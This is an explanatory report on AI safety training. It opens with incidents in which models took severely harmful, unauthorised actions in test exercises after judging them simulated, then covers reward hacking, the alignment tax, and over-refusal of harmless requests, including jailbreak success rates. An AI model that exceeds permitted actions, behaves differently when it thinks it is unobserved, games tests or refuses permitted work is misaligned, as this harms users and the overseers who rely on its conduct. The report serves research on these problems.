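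Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In a later simulation of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. They acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so it is unclear what they would do on real systems.

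The incidents fit the habit reading well, because the models abandoned ordinary caution when it kept them from reaching the solution. But the investigation did not find that reinforcement learning had taught them to do this. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs without becoming more common as training went on. In a separate test, adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning made biased reasoning rarer, as the disposition reading predicts.

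A faulty internet connection cannot account for every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Claude Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions, although the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report of unintended actions during the company's internal use of Claude as well as in evaluations.

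### Disposition or habit?

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team now puts more effort into inspecting models' internal activations, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

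The studies may disagree partly because they differ in what a model gains by misbehaving. The strongest evidence for a disposition comes from ethical dilemmas, where the model has to recognise that blackmail or sabotage is wrong. Most of the evidence for a habit comes from tasks that a model can complete only by breaking a rule, such as passing a faulty test or solving an exercise with no permitted solution. Reinforcement learning rewards completing tasks, so it may strengthen the behaviour that the rule forbids. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged this.

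Jagadeesh and colleagues' results are the best reason to think that a disposition can extend to both kinds of situation, since their model also improved on tests of reward hacking. A more demanding experiment would reward such a model for completing many tasks that it can finish only by cheating, and measure how long it stays honest. Jagadeesh and colleagues' harmful training used bad medical advice, and Zhao and colleagues' later training used ordinary tasks, so neither study tested this.

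## What does safety training cost current models?

Even if safety training produces lasting good behaviour, developers may not use it if it makes a model much worse at its job. The usual measure of this loss in performance is the alignment tax, a model's benchmark score before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that answers 80% of a set of mathematics questions correctly before safety training and 74% afterwards has a tax of 6 points. The tax is negative if the score rises.

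This definition leaves out other drawbacks of safety training. A model may keep its score in mathematics but start refusing harmless requests, which a mathematics test won't detect because its questions rarely resemble dangerous requests. Safety training also takes computing power and can delay a release. A method that lowers the tax may make one of these other drawbacks worse.

Early findings were mixed. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training on human feedback lowered small language models' scores but maintained or raised those of larger ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which such training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Of the remedies they tried, merging models by averaging their weights worked best.

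### The tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models get an extra stage of training that teaches them to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of safety training after this stage. They trained two copies of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, each on a different dataset of 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, each harmful question is followed by a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while the refusals in SafeChain come after long reasoning.

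| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more willing to give harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated these answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points but left nearly a third of the answers harmful. One of the three reasoning tests has just 30 problems, so its scores are noisy, but the model did worse on all three.

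DirectRefusal also lowered two other reasoning models' accuracy on graduate-level science questions by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered one of these models' accuracy by 8 points, and that model's share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Each safety training run on s1.1-32B took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors. Huang, Hu and colleagues concluded that a tradeoff between safety and reasoning ability seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. Later work suggests that much of the loss in reasoning ability depends on how developers do the safety training.

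### Learning from another model's words

Training on SafeChain lowered the score of the third model, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang, Hu and colleagues suspected that training lowers scores less when the examples resemble what the model would write itself.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family. Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the examples in its own words, the score fell only to 48.7%. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original examples and to 96.3% with the rewritten ones.

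Rewriting helped less with STAR-1, a dataset of refusals with reasoning based on written safety policies, raising the reasoning score after training only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Across three datasets, the model still lost 9 to 16 points when trained on the rewritten data, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the loss.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that fixed examples cause damage even if the model wrote them. A model mostly settles whether to refuse within the first few tokens of its answer, but ordinary training makes it imitate every token of the example equally. Their method, OPSA, instead corrects the model's own answers as it writes them:

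1. The model answers a request.
2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same request with an added instruction. For harmful requests, the instruction encourages refusal, and for harmless ones it encourages a helpful answer.
3. At each point in the answer, training moves the model's probabilities for the next token towards those of the frozen copy.

Training changes little where the two models already agree, so it mostly affects the tokens that matter for safety. The method depends on the added instruction, so Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions for harmful requests and chose the one that most often turned the frozen copy's unsafe answers into safe ones.

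| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 15.4% | 1.7% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% → 72.0% | 49.2% → 3.9% | 0.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% → 86.6% | 27.3% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2% → 60.9% | 73.3% → 32.3% | 0.7% → 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0% → 71.8% | 54.8% → 8.8% | 0.2% → 4.1% |

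On average, reasoning scores were 3 points higher than after training on fixed examples that the models had written themselves. Safety training lowered reasoning scores only slightly, or raised them, for every model except the smallest. But averages can hide losses on individual tests. Qwen3-8B improved only in coding, and its score on graduate-level science fell from 58.8% to 56.6%. All five models also refused more harmless requests than before.

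The models remained open to attack. Human-written jailbreak prompts worked on Qwen3-8B only 0.7% of the time on average, but at least one worked for 61.6% of the harmful behaviours tested, so an attacker who can try them all would usually succeed.

### Changing only fifty tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts training even further. It compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions to find a "refusal direction", then adds this direction to the activations of a copy of the model. The copy then refuses almost everything, including harmless requests. The safety vocabulary consists of the 50 tokens that become most distinctively likely in these refusals, such as parts of "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". As in OPSA, the original model then trains on its own answers, but it learns from the copy only how likely these 50 tokens should be.

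The training used 100 harmful requests and no general training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and the average capability score rose from 68.90 to 69.17. On Llama-3.2-3B, the success rate fell from 5.26% to 4.06%, and the capability score fell from 63.61 to 62.86. When training adjusted the whole vocabulary instead, Llama-3.2-3B's average score on mathematics and coding was about 4 points lower.

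These models were already fairly safe, so the results show that a small improvement in safety can come with little loss of performance, but not that the method could fix a reasoning model that answers most harmful questions. None of the 12 benchmarks in the main comparison directly measures refusals of harmless requests, which is a significant omission because the teacher refuses nearly everything.

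The results are also sensitive to the choice of tokens. In one variant, Li, An and colleagues chose the tokens using the original Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the copy's refusals. The resulting list was mostly line breaks and other formatting. Training on it raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 1% to 75%.

### Gradient projection

Safety training may also reduce capability by changing weights that other skills depend on. Gradient projection tries to prevent this by removing the harmful part of each change. A gradient lists how quickly a score rises as each weight increases. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are

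capability: (1, 0) and safety: (−1, 1).

Capability improves as the first weight rises. Safety improves fastest when the first weight falls and the second rises by the same amount. A small step of η(−1, 1) therefore raises safety by 2η but lowers capability by η.

Projection subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies along the capability gradient:

(−1, 1) − (−1)(1, 0) = (0, 1).

A step of η(0, 1) leaves capability unchanged, but it raises safety by η, which is half as much progress per step.

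This protection is only "first-order", because a gradient describes the slope only at the current weights, and the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose capability is w₁ − 2w₂², and both weights start at zero. The capability gradient at that point is (1, 0), as before. Moving the second weight by 0.1 lowers capability by 0.02, and moving it by 1 lowers capability by 2. Taking small steps and frequently recalculating the gradient limit this loss but don't remove it.

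Projection also achieves little if the two gradients are nearly opposite. If the safety gradient is (−1, 0.1), the projected step is (0, 0.1), which improves safety only about 1% as much as the original step. Longer steps would recover some of the lost progress but increase the losses from changing slopes. If the gradients are exactly opposite, projection leaves nothing, because every small step that improves safety also reduces capability.

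Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, estimate capability gradients from small sets of examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They recalculate these gradients every few steps and remove both directions from each safety update. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after two stages of safety training:

| Benchmark | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
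|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (StrongREJECT) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Resisting misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Projection prevented almost all of the loss in instruction-following but slightly increased the loss in general knowledge. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the instruction-following loss from 24 points to 10, but the safety score was 94.5 instead of 99.9. In a test with a single reference direction, using only helpfulness examples did little to protect factual accuracy. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which skills to protect.

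Projection also takes more computing time. One stage of training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. Mixing in general training data, a common alternative, took over 4 hours.

### Projecting only when the goals conflict

Sun, Zhang and colleagues remove the shared direction even when keeping it would help both goals. If the safety gradient were (1, 1), their method would still reduce it to (0, 1), losing an improvement in capability that would not have reduced safety. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses projection only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict.

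They also favour reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient. This preserves more of the safety signal, but it may leave the skills most at risk unprotected.

They prove that the total loss in reasoning is at most

(L/2) × the sum of (step size × length of update)² over all steps,

where L limits how quickly the slope can change. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps halves this bound if the updates stay about the same length. The proof assumes accurate gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

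Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the full method, which also includes rewards for safe reasoning and careful selection of training examples, on DeepSeek reasoning models:

| Model size | Average safety score | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

They describe the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". The averages come close to supporting this, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding benchmark fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. They also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 1,024 processors. The model's share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while its general knowledge score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. This is useful evidence that the tax can be small in a very large model, although a single knowledge test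 is a poor measure of its other skills.

### Teaching safety earlier

Developers can also combine safety training with general training before the model becomes an assistant. When Zhao and colleagues tested this method, called safety mid-training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model became safer and its average score on general tasks rose from 70.3% to 77.1%. The higher score can't be credited to safety training alone, because only about a quarter of the prompts were unsafe and the rest taught general reasoning.

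It is more informative to compare the models after later fine-tuning on reasoning by a Claude model. The version without safety mid-training scored 78.3% on general tasks, and 10.5% of harmful requests succeeded. The version with safety mid-training scored 78.1%, and 3.4% of harmful requests succeeded. A version given Tice and colleagues' alignment pretraining documents scored 76.0%, and 4.6% succeeded. On these tests, safety mid-training therefore greatly improved safety and barely reduced general performance.

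The timing mattered too. For the 4-billion-parameter model, harmful requests succeeded 22.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on the reasoning examples, but 7.5% of the time after mid-training on the same examples. When all the training prompts were unsafe, no harmful requests succeeded, but the model refused many more harmless ones and its general score fell.

### Refusing harmless requests

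A refusal counts as acceptable behaviour in Hubinger's sense, even if the request was harmless. Refusing a harmless request, such as one to explain how to "kill" a computer process, is still a loss of performance that users immediately notice and find annoying.

SAVeR² shows that a model can have a low alignment tax and still refuse many harmless prompts. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts across three tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. After safety training, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones reduced this to 22.3%, but the average score on two safety benchmarks fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version that refused 47.7%, so the small loss in capability reported there is much less impressive than it looks.

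Even a one-sentence safety reminder can make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one to Qwen3-4B's instructions, telling it not to answer forbidden questions. The model's safety score rose from 65.7% to 77.9%, but it also refused 12.5% of harmless requests, up from 6.0%.

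One proposed remedy is to keep the safety rules in a separate document, which the model can consult when a request seems doubtful. The model first learns from examples of doing this. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that look sensitive. The model tends to consult the rules too often, so training gives extra weight to whichever is rarer among its attempts, consulting the rules or answering directly.

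| Model | Measure | Before | After STAR-1 | After Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Safe answers | 65.7% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Safe answers | 68.9% | 91.2% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless requests refused | 5.1% | 18.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Safe answers | 73.8% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Harmless requests refused | 5.9% | 18.8% | 5.8% |

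These results suggest that models can become safer without refusing harmless requests more often. However, automated judges from the same family produced both the training rewards and the test scores, so the models may partly have learned what those judges score highly. The harmless-looking training requests also came from the same collection as the test on which refusals fell most.

### Low cost on a test is not a guarantee

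All of these papers measure a tradeoff on particular tests. A model that gives safe answers to 99% of test prompts may fail much more often on a new kind of attack, or in an agentic task with no obviously harmful question. Even Sun, Liu and colleagues' theorem limits only the loss in reasoning, not how often the model behaves unacceptably. Safety training can reduce performance much less than certified training does for image classifiers, but it gives no proof of how the model will behave on any given input.

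The scores are also uncertain. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that benchmark and safety scores can improve while the qualities they are meant to represent remain uncertain. It cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A loss or gain of half a point could therefore easily be noise.

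These papers also don't measure how much performance a model would lose under a stronger guarantee. A Lagrange multiplier would give the performance lost for each small tightening of a limit on harm, but a before-and-after comparison gives only the total loss from one training run. Going from 99% safe answers to 99.9999% could reduce performance far more than going from 40% to 99%.

### Who would pay?

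A developer bears most of the cost of making its model safer, while many of the benefits go to other people. Suppose a safety method would prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which $10 million would fall on the developer. If using the method would shift $20 million of the developer's sales to less cautious rivals, the developer would lose money overall, even though the public would be much better off.

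A requirement that applied to every developer would change this calculation, because customers would have fewer rivals to switch to. Some safety measures also attract enough customers to cover their cost. A company that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to choose a model that resists prompt injection. The problem is most serious for rare catastrophes, since customers may never see any benefit from preventing them.

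Delaying a model for safety work can set a developer back more than losing a few benchmark points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

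The passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) calls this delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

The delay may affect the whole field much less than it affects Anthropic, because it doesn't bind competitors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable,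 but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.
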